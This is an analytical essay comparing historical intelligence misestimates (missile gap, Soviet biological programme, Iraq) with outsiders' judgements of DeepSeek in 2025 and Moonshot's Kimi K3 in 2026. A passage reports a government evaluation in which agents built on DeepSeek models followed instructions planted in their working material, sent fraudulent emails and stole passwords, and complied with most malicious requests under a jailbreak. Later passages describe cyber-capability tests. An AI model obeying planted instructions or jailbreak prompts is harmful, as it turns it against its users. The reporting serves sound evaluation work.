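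A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), records what each part of the American intelligence community had forecast in 1960:

| Forecaster | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The forecasts tended to favour the interests of the organisations that made them. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

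By mid-1961 the estimates had fallen, but the agencies still disagreed. According to a paper in the State Department's historical series, estimates of current Soviet strength ranged from "a few" to 125. In September a new national estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to 10–25 launchers. Even the Army and Navy had forecast at least twice as many. The new information confirmed the existing estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, so the analysts had not been wrong about all Soviet missiles.

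Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist and government adviser, later wrote that the 1961 estimate had put the number of Soviet ICBMs at four, compared with about forty American ones. The estimate in fact gave a range of 10–25, though four may well be closer to the number the Soviets had deployed at their main site.

American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960 and the flights stopped. The first successful Corona spy satellite flew that August, and over the next year its photographs covered much of the territory where analysts had thought the Soviets kept their intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Until then, analysts had relied on successful Soviet tests, estimates of factory capacity and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts. They were right that the Soviet Union could build a large force. But its first ICBM was bulky and slow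 to prepare, and Soviet leaders chose to deploy very few and wait for a better one.

The analysts also had a reason to guess high. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on its Soviet analysis, describes a bias towards the most plausible worst case. Officials believed that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more defence than necessary. The retrospective criticises this approach for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when they were partly a reaction to what the United States did. If American missiles led the Soviets to build more of their own, building more than necessary increased the danger.

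### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty, which came into force in 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no system of inspections. While it was being ratified, Soviet leaders were expanding their weapons programme through Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products but also secretly developed weapons.

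Western governments did suspect a violation. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The United States asked the Soviet government about it in 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some respected Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this explanation plausible because anthrax occurs in livestock and people can catch it from meat.

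Meselson and colleagues investigated in Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed and published their findings in *Science* in 1994. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April 1979, showing that the laboratory had released anthrax into the air.

Even the governments that suspected the Soviet Union of running a secret biological weapons programme had underestimated its size. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a large programme that included work on plague. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts evaded questions but could not hide the scale of the equipment. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected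 in 1992, told Congress in 1998 that more than 60,000 people had worked on Soviet biological weapons. His figures are hard to check and some specialists have questioned his other claims, but Pasechnik's account and the visits support his claim that the programme was large.

Satellites had solved the problem of estimating missiles, but they were little help with biological weapons. A fermenter looks much the same whether it holds vaccine or a weapon, and it fits inside an ordinary building, which the treaty gave Western analysts no right to inspect. The analysts also found it hard to see why a state would run a huge programme to make weapons that its own military might struggle to use.

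### Iraq

In October 2002 the American intelligence community judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The community estimated Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons but admitted having little specific information about it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgement.

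Analysts had earlier underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a nuclear programme much larger than Western agencies had thought. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons, which it had denied for years. Many analysts were determined not to underestimate Saddam again.

Iraq had destroyed its remaining chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s. It did much of this in secret, without inspectors present, and kept poor records, so Iraqi officials could not prove their answers when the United Nations later asked what had happened to particular stocks. They also continued to obstruct inspections, partly to protect Saddam's security and partly to avoid looking weak to Iran. Analysts interpreted the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Like secrecy in an AI lab, the obstruction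 was weaker evidence than it seemed, because Iraq had reasons to obstruct inspections even without weapons to hide.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under Hans Blix, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), led by Mohamed ElBaradei, handled the nuclear side. Before they withdrew in March 2003, Blix's teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found a few empty chemical munitions and some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began to destroy the missiles. Blix complained about Iraq's cooperation and said that large quantities of weapons were still unaccounted for, but he warned the Security Council not to conclude that they existed.

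ElBaradei was more definite, reporting on 7 March that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. Iraq's aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium, were probably for rockets, and documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forged.

The American government did not believe ElBaradei. Vice President Dick Cheney said nine days later that ElBaradei was wrong, and pointed out that the IAEA had underestimated Iraq in the past. American officials expected Iraq to deceive inspectors, so they took empty sites as evidence of skilful concealment. As a result, almost nothing the inspectors could have reported would have counted in Iraq's favour. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

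The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies set up to search the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It believed Saddam hoped to restart some weapons work once sanctions ended. It also found that he had surprised his own generals shortly before the war by telling them he had no banned weapons, so until then even an honest general might have misled a foreign intelligence service.

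A commission appointed by President Bush and led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman concluded in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons. It criticised them for collecting little good evidence, analysing it badly and failing to tell readers how much depended on assumptions. Their claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one defector, codenamed Curveball, whom American intelligence officers could not interview before the war. He later admitted that he had lied.

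The commission also found that some analysts mistook an increase in suspicious satellite sightings for an increase in Iraqi activity. The sightings had risen partly because the agencies had increased their satellite coverage of suspect Iraqi sites.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but its terms of reference did not let it examine how politicians had used those conclusions. Robert Jervis reviewed the official inquiries in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) and largely agreed that politics was not the main cause of the failure. He criticised the analysts for being too certain and for ignoring the absence of evidence they should have found. But he disputed the inquiries' assumption that better methods would have produced the right answer. He thought a careful analyst in 2002 would still have judged, from Saddam's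 past and his behaviour, that Iraq probably had active programmes. His argument is stronger for October 2002 than for March 2003, because inspectors had visited hundreds of sites by the later date.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Direction of error | Missing evidence | What corrected it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic project | Too high | Reliable reports from inside the project | Agents' reports, then captured laboratories and scientists | Helped push the United States into building a bomb |
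| Soviet bomb | Too low | True uranium supply and the value of Soviet spying | Radioactive debris from the test | Surprise, and pressure for an American hydrogen bomb |
| Missile gap | Too high | Photographs of most Soviet territory | Satellites | Support for a larger American missile force |
| Soviet biological programme | Too low | Access to "civilian" institutes | Defectors, then visits | The programme grew for years under little outside pressure |
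| Iraq | Too high | Proof that Iraq had destroyed its weapons | Inspections, then a search after the invasion | War |

In every case the correction depended on new physical evidence or people with inside knowledge. But evidence was not always enough. Governments learned of the calcium shipments and received the inspectors' reports in time, but did not change their minds.

### Mistaken sprints

Belfield and Ruhl use the German and missile cases to warn against "mistaken sprints", in which a country rushes to develop a weapon because it wrongly believes a rival is ahead or close behind. They argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that there was never a German bomb for the Manhattan Project to deter, and that the project used resources that could have gone to other war production and brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. The project also gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal.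 In their view, the rush to build ICBMs likewise hastened a situation in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

One reply is that the Americans could not have known this in 1942. Suppose, with invented figures, that a German monopoly on the bomb would have been 50 times as bad as an unnecessary American project. The project would then have been worthwhile if it removed even a 2% chance of that monopoly (0.02 × 50 = 1), and in 1942 the chance looked much higher. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to support the project given what they knew at the time.

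This defence weakens as the evidence changes. By the end of 1944 a German bomb was very unlikely, but Joseph Rotblat was the only Los Alamos scientist who left because the original reason for the work had gone. The United States also deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the years after it learned that the missile gap did not exist. By then both programmes had other purposes and powerful supporters. Better and earlier intelligence might have prevented these sprints, but late corrections did little to stop them.

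Belfield and Ruhl apply the warning to claims of an "AI gap" with China. They cite Missy Cummings, an expert on AI and robotics, who argues that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily and that its rivals may then spend heavily trying to match them. Her concern applies mainly to systems that a developer or an army keeps to itself.

### How often are intelligence estimates right?

People remember these five cases because something went badly wrong, so the cases help explain how estimates fail but not how often. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the same problem in articles about forecasting, where writers who think it works list famous successes and those who doubt it list famous failures. To find an error rate, researchers have to collect all the estimates of a given kind, including the forgotten ones that were right.

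Alex Bollfrass assessed the accuracy of Cold War estimates of nuclear programmes. He reports in Good Authority that British and American estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while West and East German estimates were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates, so the overestimate of Iraq's progress in 2003 was an exception.

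When secret programmes are rare, estimates can be right most of the time and still miss the programmes that exist. If 5 countries in 100 have one, an analyst who always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time and miss all five. Bollfrass's figures are therefore better evidence that estimates are usually right than that they detect the rare, dangerous programmes.

His other findings are more useful for judging a new developer. Estimates were less accurate for large, complex programmes and for those that relied on imports, even though foreign purchases might seem easy to trace. Estimates were more accurate where the IAEA had stricter inspection rules. Inspectors who only checked declared sites still helped, because their presence made secret work harder to hide.

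Miller (2021) examined American judgements about whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons, and found that close to 80% of those that could be tested were correct. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* gives a success rate rising from 39% for 1957 to 92% for 1960. In 1957–58 analysts treated 14 judgements as certain, and only 6 proved right. In 1960–66 they treated 31 as certain, and 29 proved right. Most of the early errors were false alarms, many of them about American allies such as Canada, Italy and Japan.

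Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. Spy satellites are an unlikely explanation, because they were not aimed at the allied countries where the estimates improved most, and photographs reveal little about intentions. But the sample contains repeated judgements about the same countries, so correcting one mistaken belief about Italy could improve several of them.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) is the most detailed study of forecasts from a working intelligence unit. It covers 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached a number to each forecast, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain", and outside experts determined what happened. 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%.

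Mandel and Barnes also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The Canadians averaged 0.074. They would have scored 0.240 if they had given every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened.

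The analysts were also underconfident. Events they gave a 75% chance happened more than 75% of the time, and treating "75%" as 90% would have made their forecasts more accurate. They were most cautious on hard and important questions, perhaps because they had to defend those forecasts to managers and sceptical officials.

Mandel and Barnes left about a fifth of the numbered forecasts out of the main result because they were too vague to score clearly. Counting them as partly right or unknown raised the average score only to 0.090. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts and found no sign that the good results came mainly from easy questions. Still, most of the events in the 2014 study were due within about a year. Estimating when a hidden programme will succeed is usually harder and requires looking further ahead, and the people running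 the programme are trying to mislead the analyst.

Officials do much worse when they answer quickly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. They answered survey questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only about 58% of the time, while those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. The officials were overconfident in both cases, but more so when they believed a claim than when they rejected one.

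The two results are compatible because the Canadian forecasts went through consultation and review, while the survey measured first impressions. A written estimate by specialists therefore deserves more trust than a minister's or executive's immediate reaction to a new model. The survey's tilt towards false alarms is also compatible with Bollfrass's finding that agencies usually underestimate nuclear progress, because the survey tested quick answers to factual questions and Bollfrass studied considered estimates of a particular technology. Across all these studies, neither overestimation nor underestimation is common enough to justify adjusting every estimate up or down.

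Agencies could learn which way their estimates tend to err by recording them and checking the outcomes. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not do this. The effort might help quickly, since two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among the officials in the NATO survey.

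## What did outsiders get wrong about DeepSeek in 2025?

Observers can already check many of the judgements made about DeepSeek in January 2025, because the company later published more about its work and the US government tested its models. The Hangzhou company released an open-weight general-purpose model, V3, in late December 2024 and an open-weight reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers.

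### What people believed beforehand

Most American officials and investors had paid DeepSeek little attention. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) described a consensus that the United States had a strong lead over China. Specialists were better informed. Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis had been writing about DeepSeek for months. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) complained in *DeepSeek Debates* that the American public had not cared.

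DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. Journalists often called the lab a side project, but the scale of High-Flyer's spending suggests a stronger commitment. The fund bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export, though some were for trading. It also funded DeepSeek on its own when outside investors saw no business model.

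V3 was available for a month before the panic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) disclosed the model's size, the number and type of chips used, the hours of training and a cost of $5.576 million. It also claimed that V3 performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and anyone could download the weights to check. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice a month earlier.

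Concealment of the kind Fearon described therefore explains little of the surprise. The evidence was public, but few people were looking.

### The January panic

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Many investors had concluded that if DeepSeek could match the leading AI developers for $6 million, those developers would need fewer Nvidia chips. The share price fell by 18% according to the centre, or about 17% according to Amodei, and rose by about 9% the next day, recovering less than half of the loss.

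The White House press secretary said that President Trump saw DeepSeek as a "wake-up call" and that the National Security Council was looking into it. Meyer (2025) wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the administration appeared as blindsided as investors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Sputnik led to a mistaken belief in a missile gap, so the comparison should have prompted caution as well as alarm.

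Part of the surprise had little to do with China. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies AI, thought R1 was very good but not generally better than OpenAI's o1 or Claude. *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, a LessWrong round-up, quotes him suggesting that a free reasoning model amazed many people because they had only ever used weaker free models. Amodei suspected that users were also impressed because R1 showed its reasoning, which o1 hid.

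### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. An H800 calculates as fast as Nvidia's more famous H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek counted 2,664,000 chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. It then assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

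(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) × $2 = 2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

Patel and colleagues say DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the $2 figure is an estimate of what chip time is worth, not a price the company paid.

An outsider can check whether the hours are believable. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. About two of them go on making a prediction and four on working out how to correct the weights. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token. The active part has 37 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

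6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The 2.788 million chip-hours are about 10 billion seconds, so each chip had to perform some 330 trillion operations a second. The H800's peak is about 990 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers, a common precision in training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so running at a third of the peak is ordinary. V3 also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster.

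DeepSeek's engineers later reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take just over 54 days. Running 2,048 chips for that long uses about 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the reported total for pre-training.

All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that the company's account is consistent. Amodei noted that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on. Still, if DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the same method would give a cost of about $11 million. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so V3 would probably still have been cheaper.

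A year later, in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2026) cited Nvidia records that gave the same 2.788 million hours, and said that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. The records may not be an independent source for the number, because the words the committee quoted also appear in DeepSeek's own report. Nvidia's employees may have copied the number instead of measuring it.

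The cost figure was plausible, and DeepSeek had explained its limits. In the paragraph that gave the total, the company said it had excluded earlier research and the experiments it used to choose the model's design and data. The figure also leaves out salaries. People who set $6 million beside the billions that American companies spend were comparing one training run with entire businesses. Patel and colleagues likened this to mistaking the cost of one part for the cost of the whole product.

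### The missing figure for R1

DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base model further with reinforcement learning, in which software rewards correct answers and the model gradually learns to produce more of them. The R1 paper of January 2025 did not give the cost of this step. Patel and colleagues inferred that DeepSeek had left it out because it would reveal that the company had more chips than its public account implied.

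In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that included R1's training cost. Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025) described this as the first estimate of that cost DeepSeek had released. According to the revised paper, 512 H800 chips ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating some of the training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

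Amodei had guessed in January that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". DeepSeek's reported cost supports his guess and is evidence against the suspicion that the company was hiding an enormous amount of computing. The figure comes from DeepSeek itself, though, and omits its preparatory experiments on A100s with a smaller model. Referees can ask whether a cost fits the method in a paper, but they do not audit a company's data centres.

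Some of the coverage then repeated January's mistake. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said under its headline that DeepSeek had made R1 for $300,000, although the article later added the roughly $6 million for the base model, V3. The $294,000 paid only for improving V3.

### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

Some people marvelled at the $6 million, while others suspected that DeepSeek had a secret hoard of banned chips. Drawing on SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market, Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which it shared with High-Flyer. They thought about 10,000 were H800s, another 10,000 were H100s, and most of the rest were H20s, which are worse for training and which Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and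 that operating them cost $944 million, and it was confident that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips.

CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that DeepSeek had at least 20,000 Hopper chips. Amodei used the figure of 50,000 but warned that he could not be certain of it, and valued the chips at around $1 billion. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of the SemiAnalysis article, gave $1.3 billion for the servers, so either SemiAnalysis revised its estimate or someone miscopied it.

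Much of the apparent agreement among these estimates came from one firm, SemiAnalysis. CSET's 20,000 also came from Patel, and Amodei credited SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips that made up the 50,000. Treating these as independent estimates would be the kind of double counting Jervis warned about.

People also changed what the number referred to as they repeated it. In some interviews Amodei said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which he corrected in his essay. The error mattered because the United States had banned exports of the H100 to China since its release, whereas DeepSeek could have bought H800s legally until October 2023 and H20s after that. Having 50,000 H100s would have meant smuggling on a huge scale. SemiAnalysis's estimate implied that about a fifth of the chips were smuggled, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export rules.

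DeepSeek's engineers gave some evidence that chips were scarce. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the network they designed for V3 could connect up to 16,384 chips, but that they deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This describes one cluster, so DeepSeek may have had many more chips elsewhere. Still, it counts somewhat against Amodei's claim that DeepSeek's resources were not much more limited than those of American companies.

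A large stock of chips and a cheap final run are quite compatible. Twenty thousand chips supply about 175 million chip-hours a year (20,000 × 8,760), so V3's training would have used about 1.6% of one year's supply. The rest was available for experiments, failed attempts, customers and High-Flyer's trading. The sums that people quoted in 2025 measured very different things:

| Amount | What it covers | Who gave it |
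|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | Training that turned V3's base model into R1 | DeepSeek |
| $5.6 million | V3's final training | DeepSeek |
| Over $500 million | DeepSeek's investment in chips | Patel and colleagues |
| About $1 billion | Value of 50,000 Hopper chips | Amodei |
| About $1.6 billion | All of DeepSeek's servers | Patel and colleagues |

### How far behind was it?

The claim of parity depended on which American model people used for comparison. V3 beat GPT-4o on many tests, but Patel and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months earlier. R1 was closer to the leaders, since OpenAI had announced o1 only in September 2024. Patel and colleagues said DeepSeek caught up this quickly because reasoning training was new and small amounts of compute still produced large gains. They also accused DeepSeek of leaving out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead, and noted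 that OpenAI had already shown much better results from its next model, o3.

Amodei put V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold each year, and judged that V3 was enough worse than the best American models to explain another twofold difference in cost. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year before. Eight times its $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with his figure of a "few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He concluded that V3's cost was at best on trend, and that what was new was that the first company to achieve the expected reduction was Chinese.

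The argument is good, but both factors are Amodei's own estimates, and the American costs behind them are private. He also ran a competitor and had called for stricter export controls a few weeks earlier. His claim that R1 was much less interesting than V3 has held up less well. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the LessWrong copy of his essay, objected that he had overlooked R1-Zero, which learned to reason without human worked examples. In September, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's research on reinforcement learning in language models.

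Amodei thought DeepSeek's success made export controls more important, while Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) took it as a sign that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to be efficient. V3 could not settle the disagreement because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the first version of the controls had allowed and that the US government banned only in October 2023. The model was therefore a poor test of the rules in force during the debate, and each side could fit it into the theory it already held.

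### The government's test

CAISI's evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI built the others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.) In software engineering and cybersecurity the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. The size of the gap varied a great deal, as a selection of scores that NIST published later alongside its test of a Moonshot model makes clear:

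| Benchmark | Subject | Better of GPT-5 and Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 |
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 66.7 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 66.7 | 54.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 90.2 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 82.2 | 77.7 |

V3.1 nearly matched the leaders on general knowledge but was far behind in cybersecurity. Gpt-oss is the fairest comparison for a company choosing a model to run on its own computers, because it was the only American model in the test with open weights. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on three of these five benchmarks.

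CAISI also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. It found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level across 13 performance benchmarks. The comparison covers the cost of using a model and doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on training, but it undercuts the belief that DeepSeek had a lasting price advantage. Patel and colleagues had already suspected in January that the company was selling access at cost to win customers.

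The widest gaps were in security. CAISI tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by planting malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a prompt worded to get round a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. These results are good evidence about the risks of using DeepSeek's models but much weaker evidence about the company's intentions, because a lab in a hurry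 may neglect safeguards without intending harm.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said CAISI's report made it clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is fair for the cybersecurity results but not for the knowledge tests. CAISI called the results preliminary, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* noted that the testers had not included DeepSeek's new V3.2. Benchmark scores also cannot support the phrase "adversary AI", which South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* singled out, because it expresses a view of China.

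Lutnick's department was also responsible for the tests, and he presented them as an achievement of the president's AI plan. He had as much reason to play down DeepSeek as SemiAnalysis's critics of "hype" had to correct the excitement in January. Officials went from alarm to something like triumph in eight months, though DeepSeek stayed close to the leaders throughout.

### Which beliefs were too high, too low or right?

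Before January 2025, most outsiders underrated DeepSeek. Its models were already good and its owners had already spent heavily, and anyone who followed the company could have known both. Lutnick also underrated DeepSeek when he called it "far behind." People were also slow to see how widely others would use its models. CAISI found that downloads of them had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

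Outsiders who believed that DeepSeek had caught up with the best American models for $6 million overestimated the company, because they exaggerated the model's standing and left out most of DeepSeek's spending. Investors who sold Nvidia shares also wrongly assumed that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Amodei argued that labs put such savings into better models instead, and Patel and colleagues reported within days that DeepSeek's popularity was pushing up prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200. The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s was also too high, even by the estimate it came from.

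The people who got closest had read the V3 report and taken its figures to mean only what the report said they meant. The reported training cost has held up under every check that outsiders can make. Amodei's estimate of a seven-to-ten-month lag also looks sound, and in 2026 NIST put a later model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind the American leaders. DeepSeek's total stock of chips is much less certain, because estimates still rest mainly on one firm's analysis and no test of a released model can reveal how many chips its developer owns.

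## Why did Kimi K3 surprise observers in 2026, and how large is the gap?

By July 2026, observers had had eighteen months to learn from DeepSeek, and the most useful lesson had been published more than a year earlier. In April 2025, the RAND researcher Lennart Heim predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would probably equal American ones that year, and he warned American officials against overreacting. He compared compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still build a flagship product, but it can't make or sell as many units. By the same reasoning, a chip shortage limits how many customers a Chinese lab can serve more than it limits the quality of its best model.

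Heim's date was too early. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by at least four months since 2023. His reasoning was sound, but not everyone had absorbed it. About a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3, Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder reported that early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but below the best American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SemiAnalysis's sentence may have been literally true, but anyone who took it to mean that Chinese labs would stay far behind was wrong within days.

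K3 was the second surprise in about a month. In June the Beijing lab Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that caught everyone off guard, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Earlier in the year even Chinese developers had doubted they could outclass American models before 2030. Investors who had panicked over DeepSeek mostly ignored GLM-5.2, partly because it had become harder to tell how good a Chinese model was.

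### Moonshot's claims and the first reactions

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 and by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot published K3's scores on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. All three American models had come out in the previous seven weeks, so someone who saw only these results could reasonably conclude that Moonshot had caught up.

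But Moonshot had picked the 35 benchmarks itself, and 24 of them tested vision or work with software tools. None tested cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or handling very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

Independent rankings were also mixed. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's general index and first on WebDev Arena, where models design web pages. It matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run AI models quickly. That skill is especially valuable to a lab short of chips, because faster code lets it run more experiments on the same hardware.

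Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, called K3 "insanely good". Dean Ball of OpenAI thought that in long coding sessions it matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026, which implies a lag of roughly four to six months. This was only his personal impression, but analysts later made similar estimates from test scores.

### The joint cyber tests

Governments had become quicker at checking such claims. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek eight months after R1 came out, whereas the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after K3 did.

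The two institutes used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent security flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the software to running any code on the victim's machine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives K3's score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 never reached the final stage, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

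The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated attack against a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, the leading American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

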